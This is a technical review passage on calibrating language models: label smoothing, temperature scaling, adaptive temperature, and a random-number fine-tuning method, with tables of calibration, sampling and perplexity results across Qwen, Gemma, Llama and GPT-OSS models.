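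The idea is older than neural networks. Early language models counted how often each word followed the previous few, and gave zero probability to any sequence missing from the training text. A simple remedy was to add a small number to every count. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti et al., 2024) proves that training such a counting model with label smoothing is equivalent to adding this number.

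They also tested smoothing on small Transformers trained on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. The add-to-every-count method lowered test perplexity from 147.12 to 142.10. A method that mixes in overall word frequencies as well as the uniform distribution lowered it to 137.41. Smoothing with word frequencies also did slightly better than uniform smoothing in the Penn Treebank test. This is expected, since word frequencies give less probability to unlikely words than a uniform distribution does.

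Modern language models also overfit when developers train them too many times on too little text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 passes over its data reached its lowest validation loss at pass 16, and the loss kept rising after that. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), two models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached their lowest validation loss within about five passes. By pass 32, the loss had risen by 2.7 to 2.8 nats. Replacing some tokens at random, another way to discourage memorization, reduced the rise to 2.04 nats in the larger model and 1.58 in the smaller one.

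Large language models normally see each piece of text far fewer times during pretraining, so there is little overfitting for smoothing to correct. The main effect of smoothing on ordinary text should therefore be the cost calculated above. Post-training can change this by making a model overconfident again.

### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, making the models overconfident about their answers to multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues had found supervised instruction tuning much less harmful to calibration in one Mistral family, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled whole answers, while Huang and colleagues used the model's confidence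 in each answer choice.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The calibration errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were:

| Instruction data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
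| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing restored much of the lost answer calibration and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

It worked less well in small Llama models. The benefit was clear at 8 billion parameters, but much weaker at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the last step of the network, which turns a vector of $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the hidden size, into a score for each token, called a logit. A larger gap between the top logit and the rest means more confidence. They prove that a small hidden size limits how large the logits can get, while a large vocabulary leaves more other tokens to share the probability. Together these put a floor under the entropy of any prediction. For a large vocabulary the floor is approximately

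$$H_{\min} \approx \ln(1+V\gamma) + \frac{V\gamma\,\rho\sqrt{D}}{1+V\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}},$$

where $\rho$ depends on the size of the network's weights and activations. A small model with a large vocabulary may be unable to become very overconfident, and label smoothing has nothing to offer a model that is not overconfident.

This explanation depends heavily on $\rho$. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 and a hidden size of 2,304. Its entropy floor would be about 1.9 nats if $\rho$ were 0.3, but only 0.02 nats if $\rho$ were 0.4, which would hardly restrict it. Despite its small size and very large vocabulary, Gemma 2 2B was badly overconfident and benefited most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on its logits. But capping the logits should raise the floor and make overconfidence harder, so this part of the explanation seems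 backwards.

They measured accuracy and calibration error, but not perplexity or any other measure of text likelihood. The 11% limit can't substitute for those measurements, because it applies to a perfect fit on text like the responses in the instruction data. It gives no guarantee for novels or web pages.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling leaves the network alone and adjusts its output with a single number $T$:

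$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, one below 1 sharpens it, and $T = 1$ leaves it unchanged. The tokens' ranking by probability stays the same, so the model's top choice does too. People often set the temperature by hand to make generated text more or less varied. To calibrate a model, Guo and colleagues instead chose the $T$ that minimized log loss on examples set aside for this.

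This choice cannot raise the log loss on those examples, because $T = 1$ is one of the options. In the earlier example, where a model gives 90% to a token that comes next 70% of the time, the best temperature is about 2.6, which turns 90% into 70%.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the loss in this procedure is a convex function of $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. They also prove that, at the minimum, the average entropy of the predictions equals their log loss on the same examples. In the example above, both are 0.611 nats. Braverman and colleagues studied a similar entropy calibration, but they measured entropy on text that the model generates rather than on existing text. Mattei and Loureiro also show that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is closest to the original in KL divergence.

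The procedure can fail on a very small set of examples. If the model's top choice happens to be right every time, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain. This almost never happens with ordinary text, because even a good model often guesses the next word wrong.

Moderately flattening an overconfident model's predictions can make ordinary text much more likely, which is the opposite of the original worry. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) found that raising the temperature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small post-trained model, lowered its perplexity on held-out text by 27.4%. This is a reduction in loss of 0.32 nats per token from flattening alone, with no new knowledge of the text.

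The guarantee does not extend to other text. If a developer fits the temperature of 2.6 on the first source and then uses it on a second source where the model's 90% predictions were already calibrated, those predictions also fall to 70%, and perplexity on the second source rises by 12%.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that a fixed model needs a separate temperature for each dataset, and proposes training the model so that one temperature works for all of them. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits different temperatures for different types of question, but notes that a shared temperature cannot correct both an overconfident source and an underconfident source of the same type.

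### A separate temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, let the temperature change from token to token. They argue that a single temperature suits language poorly, because the tokens that carry the actual answer are only a small part of a response. Their method keeps the model frozen and adds one Transformer layer, which reads the model's internal state and sets a temperature for the next token. They trained this layer on general instructions and responses, then tested it on three unrelated sets of questions. The table gives the calibration errors:

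| Model | Questions | No correction | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
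| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

The adaptive method had the lower error in every row, often by a wide margin. In one case, however, its Brier score was worse than that of a single temperature, at 0.200 versus 0.185 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA. The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) later found that a single fitted temperature did better than more sophisticated token-level methods when confidence referred to the meaning of an answer.

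Xie and colleagues do not report perplexity, but their training loss gives some reason to worry that it may have worsened. The loss is the usual log loss when the model's top token is right, but when that token is wrong, the target is the uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, regardless of which token came next. They chose this loss because plain log loss and ordinary label smoothing both left larger calibration errors on MMLU.

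The uniform target is a reasonable way to express ignorance about a factual answer, but in ordinary prose the top token is often wrong because several words would do. Suppose a model correctly gives three words 40%, 30% and 20%, and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100,000 tokens. Its top word is wrong 60% of the time. With equal weights on the two parts of the loss, as in the main tests, the temperature that minimizes the loss at this position is about 1.26. That temperature cuts the top word's probability to 17% and raises the total probability of the 100,000 unlikely tokens from 10% to 59%. Log loss rises by 0.54 nats, which increases perplexity by about 70%. A real added layer would not fit every position this closely, and an overconfident model would gain something from the higher temperature, so the net effect on ordinary text could go either way.

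## Training a model to sample from a requested distribution

Baldelli and colleagues tested Calibration Fine-Tuning, a random-number training method, on twelve models. Unlike label smoothing and confidence penalties, it uses no ordinary text. Its training targets spread probability over the numbers that fit a request and give none to any other token.

### From a prompt to a target for every token

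Each training prompt asks for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tells the model to output only the number. A program lists the valid answers and calculates the probability of each.

The possible values of a binomial distribution are a short list of whole numbers. A Gaussian can produce infinitely many values, so the program cuts off the most extreme 0.1% at each end and picks evenly spaced values from what remains. It writes them to at most five decimal places. Each value gets the probability of the interval around it. The two end values also get all the probability beyond them, which makes the lowest value for this Gaussian, about −3.09, roughly 50 times as likely as the next value. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut can distort distributions with heavy tails.

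The model writes a number token by token, so it needs a target for each token. The program gets these from a prefix tree, which groups the valid numbers by how they begin. Take a list of three numbers, with one digit per token: 1 with probability 0.5, 12 with probability 0.3, and 2 with probability 0.2. The numbers 1 and 12 both begin with "1", so the target for "1" as the first token is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The rest of the tree follows in the same way:

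| Written so far | Target for the next token |
|---|---|
| nothing | "1": 0.8, "2": 0.2 |
| 1 | stop: 0.625, "2": 0.375 |
| 12 | stop: 1 |
| 2 | stop: 1 |

After "1", the probability of stopping is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, because 0.5 of the 0.8 belongs to the number 1 and the other 0.3 to the number 12. In general, if $s$ is the text of the answer so far, the target for the next token $v$ is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of answers that start with } s \text{ and then } v}{\text{total probability of answers that start with } s}.$$

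The soft-target variant compares these targets with the model's own next-token distribution by KL divergence. If the model gives 0.95 to "1" and 0.05 to "2" as the first token, it pays

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.95} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05} \approx 0.14 \text{ nats}.$$

For each training example, the program draws one answer from the target distribution, follows it through the tree, and averages the divergences at the positions along the way.

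Putting probability on anything that is not a valid number also increases the loss. If the model gives half its probability to openings such as "Sure", and splits the other half between "1" and "2" in the correct proportion, this adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. The targets also often put all the probability on one token. In the example, the target probability of stopping after "12" or "2" is 1, whereas label smoothing would always set it below 1. So even on the training prompts, the soft-target loss rewards more spread among valid numbers and less spread everywhere else, rather than flattening in general.

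The hard-target variant draws answers in the same way but trains on them with ordinary log loss, as if they were text to imitate. With the same model, an answer that begins with "1" has a loss of 0.05 nats at the first token, and one that begins with "2" has a loss of 3.00. Since four in five answers begin with "1", the average is 0.64 nats. This is the soft-target loss of 0.14 plus the target's entropy of 0.50, which training cannot change, so the same predictions minimize both losses. But each hard-target example is a single draw, so the model needs many of them to learn the proportions that one soft-target example contains exactly.

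### Models and training runs

Baldelli and colleagues trained attention-layer adapters with both variants on these post-trained models:

- five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters
- four Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion
- two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion
- GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights

For models that can reason in writing before they answer, the researchers switched this off, so that training covered only the number itself.

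The training prompts, 1,988 in all, covered 24 families of distribution. The researchers kept another 12 families for testing. Some of these are close relatives of training families, such as a Gaussian cut off at both ends. Others are quite different, such as a mixture of four Gaussians, which has four peaks inside its range, when no training family has more than one. (The study's project page describes an earlier version with 30 families, six of them held out. The current paper adds six more held-out families, including the Gaussian mixtures.)

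| | Soft-target | Hard-target |
|---|---|---|
| Most values on a list | 1,001 | 16,384 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 2 |
| Answers drawn per prompt in each pass | 1 | 16 |
| Updates to the adapter | 189 | 1,988 |
| Median training time on four A100 GPUs | 1.8 minutes | 18.3 minutes |

The hard-target runs had more than ten times as many updates, so differences in results between the variants may come from the amount of training as much as from the loss.

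### Better random numbers

To measure sampling error, Baldelli and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each test prompt and calculated the Wasserstein distance from the target. This is the average distance that the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target distribution. They divided it by the width of the target's central 90%, so that an error of 0.25 means an average move of a quarter of that width. They also measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the targets from the prefix tree. On the held-out families, a selection of the models scored as follows:

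| Model | Sampling error: original | Soft | Hard | KL divergence: original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 6.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 3.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.247 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 6.24 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 | 10.27 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.168 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 2.53 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
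| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Across all the models, sampling error typically fell by a factor of two to four. The very large improvement for Llama 3.2 3B is misleading because a few enormous numbers inflated the original error. Even a single bad sample can do this. For example, the original GPT-OSS-20B once produced a number with more than 30 digits when asked for a draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The table gives medians across families, which remove the effect of most of these outliers but not all.

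Some of the gain could come from models following instructions better, since weak models often failed to produce a number. The smallest Qwen model gave a valid number only 9.5% of the time before training and about 75% after. But Qwen3 14B gave valid answers 95.5% of the time before training, and its sampling error still fell by more than half.

The models did not depend on the exact wording of the training prompt either. Baldelli and colleagues tried three other versions of it on half of the held-out prompts, including one phrased as a question and one that began with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. In all twelve models, the KL divergence with the worst wording after training was lower than with the best wording before training. The smallest models were the most sensitive to wording. For Qwen3 1.7B with hard targets, the divergence was 1.10 when the prompt gave the parameters in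 a structured data format, and between 0.53 and 0.73 with the other wordings.

A prompting method called String Seed of Thought has the same goal but involves no training, so it cannot affect how the model predicts unrelated text. The model writes a random string and then reasons from it to an answer. On six of the held-out families, this lowered the sampling error of Qwen3 14B from 0.246 to 0.164, but only 60% of the answers were valid. Soft-target training lowered the error to 0.085 on the same families, with every answer valid. The prompting method also made several models worse, and each sample takes more compute because the reasoning is long.

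### Random cities and weekdays

An ordinary random number generator can sample from a known mathematical distribution exactly and with less compute than a language model. Baldelli and colleagues see their method as useful for requests whose valid answers are hard to list, such as a random city. They tested this with 102 prompts for random names, animals, foods and the like.

Their main measure was first-token support, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability for the first token of its answer. They also sampled 100 answers to each prompt and counted the distinct ones.

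| Model | First-token support: original | Soft | Hard | Distinct answers: original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 | 711.2 | 501.6 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5 | 536.2 | 194.0 | 10.9% | 49.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 5.8% | 40.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84.6 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 52.5% | 17.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 85.6 | 78.9 | 36.4% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
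| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.0 | 289.0 | 212.4 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 77.1% |

The averages for Qwen3 14B are high partly because a few prompts had very broad predictions. The median still rose from 2 tokens to 211 with soft targets and to 91 with hard targets, even though the training included only requests for numbers.

The broader predictions led to more varied answers in most models. When asked for a random city, Gemma 3 27B chose one of four cities 74% of the time before training. Its four most common cities made up 15% of answers after training with soft targets and 24% with hard targets. But the answers were still far from evenly spread. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3 14B chose Wednesday 80% of the time before training, and its most common day still made up about 40% of answers afterward.

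In both Llama models, the answers became much less varied, although first-token support rose or hardly changed. This is possible because first-token support depends heavily on unlikely tokens. For example, a model that gives 82% to one token and spreads the other 18% evenly over 200 more needs about 90 tokens to cover 90% of its probability, but a hundred samples from it would contain only about 18 different first tokens. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model's averages after training were close to these counts of 90 and 18. The actual distributions may look different, but the example shows why a large first-token support is weak evidence of an even spread.

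More variety also doesn't help if the answers are bad. NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended generation, collects ten answers to each prompt, groups those with similar meanings, and gives credit for quality only to the first answer in each group. The combined score improved in eight of the twelve models, rising from 3.39 to 4.10 in Qwen3 14B with soft targets, but fell from 3.79 to 2.18 in GPT-OSS-20B. On the larger part of the test, which uses real user prompts, GPT-OSS-20B went from 4.9 different answers out of ten to 8.6, but its quality score dropped by almost half. Much of that model's new variety evidently came from worse answers.

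### Lost arithmetic and broken formats

The clearest cost was in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems told as short stories. Baldelli and colleagues used a 100-question sample and statistically adjusted each score to estimate the result on the full test. The averages over the twelve models were:

| Scoring | Original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (the answer must be in a set format) | 0.494 | 0.321 | 0.414 |
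| Flexible (the final number may be anywhere) | 0.645 | 0.529 | 0.551 |

Since the flexible score fell as well, the models were not just writing correct answers in the wrong format. The loss was also very uneven. For four of the models, Baldelli and colleagues give the plain accuracy under flexible scoring:

| Model | Original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
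| Gemma 3 12B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

GPT-OSS-20B almost completely lost the ability to solve these problems. A fall of 60 percentage points in one model lowers a twelve-model average by 5 points, so GPT-OSS-20B may account for a large share of the average loss under flexible scoring. Average scores rose slightly, however, on MMLU and two tests of everyday reasoning, and barely changed on a test of common misconceptions.

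Another test asked the models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Here the distribution is only one requirement among several, since each question also needs four options, a marked answer and so on. Soft-target training made seven of the models worse at following the format:

| Model | Well-formed questions: original | Soft | Hard |
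|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.6% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.7% | 61.6% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 21.2% | 35.1% |

Among well-formed questions, the correct answers usually became more evenly spread across the answer letters. In Qwen3 4B, for example, the share of correct answers that would have to move to another letter for a perfect balance fell from 19% to 12%. But in the larger Llama model, it rose from 7% to 19%.

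Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the training discourages reasoning. Every training answer is a number with no working, so the model may learn to keep its answers short, which would hurt most on problems that need several steps. This explanation fits the collapse of GPT-OSS-20B, a model built to reason at length. It would also help explain the broken multiple-choice questions, which are much longer than a number. But Qwen3 14B can also reason at length, went through the same training, and did slightly better on the mathematics problems afterwards. A direct test would be to mix worked solutions into the training data and see whether performance still drops.

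Drops like these can occur without the model getting worse at predicting text in general. The mathematics test used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. If the probability of starting with a bare number rises from 45% to 55%, and that of starting with a worked solution falls from 55% to 45%, the model switches from always showing its work to never showing it. The same change at one position would hardly affect the average loss over a long document. Indeed, GPT-OSS-20B's perplexity on PALOMA fell after both kinds of training.

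### Two related methods

Two earlier methods also train models to spread their answers. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, trained models on lists of acceptable answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, used a much wider collection of tasks, including surveys and free text. The three studies differ in where they started, what they trained on and how they checked for side effects:

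| | Baldelli and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Sorensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Post-trained Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS | Post-trained Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral | Pretrained Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 |
| Size (billions of parameters) | 0.6 to 27 | 7 to 13 | 8 to 14 |
| Training data | Random numbers from 24 families of distribution | Names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations | Surveys, preferences, random draws and varied texts |
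| Main check for side effects | Perplexity on unrelated text, and short benchmarks | Graded answers to general questions | Log loss on the outputs of held-out tasks, and general benchmarks |

Only Baldelli and colleagues' check addresses the worry about ordinary text directly.

#### Lists of acceptable answers

Zhang and colleagues found the same narrow choices in older models. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, Llama 2 answered 5 more than 60% of the time. Training it on this request raised the entropy of its answers from 1.07 to 2.29 nats, just short of the maximum of 2.30.

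Their loss compares whole answers with the target distribution, and the same predictions minimize both it and the soft-target loss. In the three-number example, suppose the model gives 0.95 and 0.05 to the first token as before, and stops after "1" with a probability of 0.9. The divergence at the second token is 0.27 nats. The model should reach that token in 80% of answers, so the total is 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.35 nats. Comparing the probabilities of the three complete numbers gives the same result.

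The training carried over to new kinds of request. Zhang and colleagues trained on five of their six categories and tested on the sixth. When they left occupations out of training, the number of different occupations Gemma gave in 1,000 samples still rose from about 52 to 148. Training on all six categories also made longer texts more varied. The original Llama 2 gave 1985 as the year of birth in 764 of 1,000 invented biographies, compared with 211 after training.

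To check for side effects, they used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to general questions. The scores hardly changed. This is reassuring about the quality of conversation, but it is little evidence about text likelihood, since a model can write equally good answers while giving lower probability to other people's writing.

Baldelli and colleagues reran this method on four of their own models and compared it with soft-target training. On the held-out mathematical distributions, the KL divergence of Qwen3 14B fell from 3.27 to 1.80 with the older method and to 0.31 with soft-target training. They attribute the gap to the data released with the older method, in which every list gives all its answers equal probability, so the model is never trained on unequal probabilities.

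The two methods had similar results on the older method's own categories. When the tested category was left out of training, the older method produced a more even spread in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 12B, while soft-target training produced a more even spread in Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS-20B. The older method had an advantage in this comparison because its models had trained on five similar categories, while the soft-target models had trained only on numbers.

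On the same test, the soft-target models put more probability on invalid answers. In Qwen3 14B, the share of answers that were on the lists fell from 80% to 65%. Some of the unlisted answers were reasonable ones that the lists had missed. But the lists are complete for four of the six categories, and Baldelli and colleagues consider the extra unlisted answers in those categories a real drawback. So some probability moved to wrong tokens, at least on requests for something random, even though the training targets gave those tokens no probability.

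#### Learning from many examples in one prompt

Sorensen and colleagues took their data from more than 40 sources. In a typical training example, the model reads a short description of a task, such as predicting how one person answers a survey, followed by that person's answers in random order. Training uses ordinary log loss, computed only on the answers.

This format rewards both spread and confidence. For the first answer, the model has little information about the person, so it should spread its probability roughly as opinions vary among people who fit the description. By the tenth, the context includes nine earlier answers, and the model should be more confident if they clearly favor one prediction. A model whose predictions became flatter everywhere would do badly on the later answers.

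They trained for only one pass over the data, to avoid the overconfidence that comes from memorizing particular answers, and tested on tasks from sources kept out of training. In 21 comparisons with the pretrained models, the trained models' probabilities were closer to the target distribution in 10, about as close in 10, and further away in one. On questions about the contents of an urn, training reduced the mismatch for Gemma 3 12B from 0.071 to 0.021, where zero is a perfect match. The developer's own post-trained version scored 0.185.

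Their test tasks include free text, which makes the results more relevant to text likelihood than those of Zhang and colleagues. One task is to predict prompts that people wrote to chatbots, after seeing a few examples. The average log loss per prompt was:

| Model | Pretrained | Spectrum Tuning | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4 | 70.2 | 117 |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.2 | 69.1 | 97.8 |
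| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 77.6 |

Spectrum Tuning barely changed the loss, while standard post-training raised it considerably, especially in Gemma and Qwen. In the free-text comparisons with pretrained models, Spectrum Tuning was significantly better in four, worse in one, and about equal in 28. So a model can learn to match requested distributions with almost no increase in log loss on new free-text tasks, at least when those tasks use the format it was trained on.

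In an experiment closer to the setup of Baldelli and colleagues, Sorensen and colleagues also applied their training to the post-trained versions of the models. Before this training, the free-text loss of these versions was on average 30% higher than that of the models trained from pretrained weights. Afterward, it was 5% higher. Part of this improvement may come from adapting to the test's format, since the post-trained models are tuned for conversation and the test gives them a description and a series of examples. But the result also shows that training a post-trained model to match distributions can make human writing more likely under the model, because post-training had made that writing less likely.

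## Held-out perplexity in Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS

The random-number training used no ordinary text, so almost any document can serve as held-out text. Baldelli and colleagues used text from PALOMA and scored each of the twelve models as released, with the soft-target adapter, and with the hard-target adapter. Perplexity stayed level or fell in 11 of the 12 models under soft-target training, and in 10 under hard-target training. The clearest exception was the smaller Llama model, whose perplexity rose slightly under both.

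### The test text

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, built the benchmark from 16 sources of English text and code. They divided these into 546 domains, such as individual subreddits and programming languages, because a good score on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Baldelli and colleagues used the seven sources that the benchmark lists as standard tests of language modeling:

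| Source | Contents | Tokens in test set (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Web pages, Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code, Reddit | 3.00 | 42% |
| C4 | Filtered web pages | 1.00 | 14% |
| mC4 | Filtered web pages, English portion | 1.00 | 14% |
| RefinedWeb | Filtered web pages | 1.00 | 14% |
| RedPajama | An imitation of the first Llama model's training data | 0.70 | 10% |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles | 0.27 | 4% |
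| Penn Treebank | *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989 | 0.10 | 1% |

These seven sources cover 18 of the 546 domains. The test left out the other nine sources, which include tweets, posts from fringe forums and a much wider range of programming languages. It also barely tested languages other than English.

Each model reads the text in windows of 2,048 tokens, with each window overlapping the previous one by half. Without the overlap, the model would have to predict tokens just after a window boundary from almost no earlier text, even in the middle of a long document. Magnusson and colleagues recommend non-overlapping windows, which take less computation, so these perplexities should not be compared with other published PALOMA scores. The before-and-after comparison is unaffected because all three versions of a model read the same windows.

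Baldelli and colleagues then pooled the log loss of the tokens from all seven sources, so larger sources count for more. If the researchers used the full test sets, Dolma has about thirty times the weight of Penn Treebank.

Magnusson and colleagues also ask developers to remove the test text from their pretraining data. That is no longer possible for models that are already public, and some of them were probably trained on some of these pages, so their absolute perplexities may be too low. But the adapters were trained only on requests for numbers and the numbers given in response, so they cannot have lowered perplexity by memorizing the test text.

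### Results for the twelve models

A negative change in this table means that the text became more likely under the model.

| Model | Original perplexity | Soft-target | Change | Hard-target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19.73 | 19.27 | −2.3% | 19.64 | −0.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.50 | 14.60 | −5.8% | 14.78 | −4.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.40 | 12.52 | −6.6% | 12.71 | −5.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.77 | 10.33 | −4.1% | 10.46 | −2.9% |
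| Qwen3 14B | 9.77 | 9.54 | −2.4% | 9.58 | −1.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29.48 | 28.92 | −1.9% | 29.54 | +0.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.68 | 21.51 | −12.8% | 22.16 | −10.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.56 | 36.34 | −35.7% | 47.99 | −15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.87 | 23.53 | −9.0% | 24.26 | −6.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.15 | 15.32 | +1.1% | 15.45 | +2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.04 | 12.04 | 0.0% | 12.00 | −0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 103.73 | 99.95 | −3.6% | 70.17 | −32.4% |

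The Qwen results are the most consistent. All five models improved under both variants, and the soft-target variant helped more each time. The gains were largest in the 4-billion-parameter model and smaller toward both ends of the size range. Larger models predicted the text better than smaller ones, both before and after training.

The changes in Gemma were larger and less consistent. Perplexity hardly changed in the 1-billion-parameter model but fell by 6% to 13% in the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models. The 12-billion-parameter model had the biggest percentage drop in the study, from 56.56 to 36.34. However, its original perplexity was unusually high, more than double that of the 4-billion-parameter model, and even after the drop it predicted the text worse than the smallest Gemma did. All four original Gemma models had higher perplexity than the smallest Qwen.

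The only losses above 1% came from Llama 3.2 1B. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct tokens fell from 6.60% to 6.53% with soft targets and to 6.47% with hard targets. These losses are small compared with those in the translation experiments on label smoothing, where the lighter setting raised perplexity by 5%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama was practically unchanged.

GPT-OSS-20B had by far the highest perplexity both before and after training. The hard-target adapter cut its perplexity by about a third, but it was still seven times that of Qwen3 14B. The same adapter nearly eliminated the model's ability to solve grade-school mathematics problems, so the lower perplexity does not show that the model was working well overall.

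The counts of 11 and 10 depend on some very small differences. The soft-target count of 11 includes Llama 3.2 3B, which tied, and the hard-target count of 10 excludes Gemma 3 1B, whose perplexity rose by 0.2%. If changes below 1% are ignored, soft-target training improved ten models, left one unchanged and made one worse, while hard-target training improved eight, left three unchanged and made one worse.

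The twelve trials are also not independent. The five Qwen models share a tokenizer and probably much of their training, so whatever improved one may have improved them all. Three of the four families mostly improved and one did not, which is weak evidence about how a fifth would do.

### The same changes in bits per byte

Perplexity is an exponential, so it makes changes in log loss look large. Bits per byte shows their real size. The original Gemma 3 12B needed about 5.82 bits per token, and its tokens averaged about 4.26 bytes on this text, so its score was

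$$\frac{\log_2 56.56}{4.26} \approx \frac{5.82}{4.26} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits per byte}.$$

With the soft-target adapter, the bits per token fell to 5.18 and the score to about 1.22. The text became 11% cheaper to encode, though perplexity fell by 36%. In the next table, the last column gives the size to which each model could compress a million bytes of such text, in thousands of bytes:

| Model and adapter | Change in perplexity | Bits per byte | Change | Compressed size |
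|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, soft | −35.7% | 1.367 → 1.217 | −11.0% | 170.9 → 152.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, hard | −32.4% | 1.491 → 1.366 | −8.4% | 186.4 → 170.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, soft | −6.6% | 0.869 → 0.846 | −2.6% | 108.6 → 105.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, hard | +2.0% | 0.884 → 0.890 | +0.7% | 110.5 → 111.3 |

Soft-target training moved the 4-billion-parameter Qwen almost a third of the way to the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen's score of 0.796. That is a surprisingly large gain from 189 updates on random numbers. Llama 3.2 1B got worse by at most 8% of the gap between it and the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

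### Results by source

On their project page, Baldelli and colleagues point out that at least one of the two variants beat the original on every source. The averages over the twelve models support a stronger statement, since both variants did:

| Source | Perplexity: original | Soft | Hard | Bits per byte: original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 60.63 | 42.31 | 27.84 | 0.920 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
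| C4 | 48.74 | 41.62 | 42.36 | 1.089 | 1.060 | 1.068 |
| Dolma | 20.95 | 18.77 | 19.05 | 0.968 | 0.942 | 0.947 |
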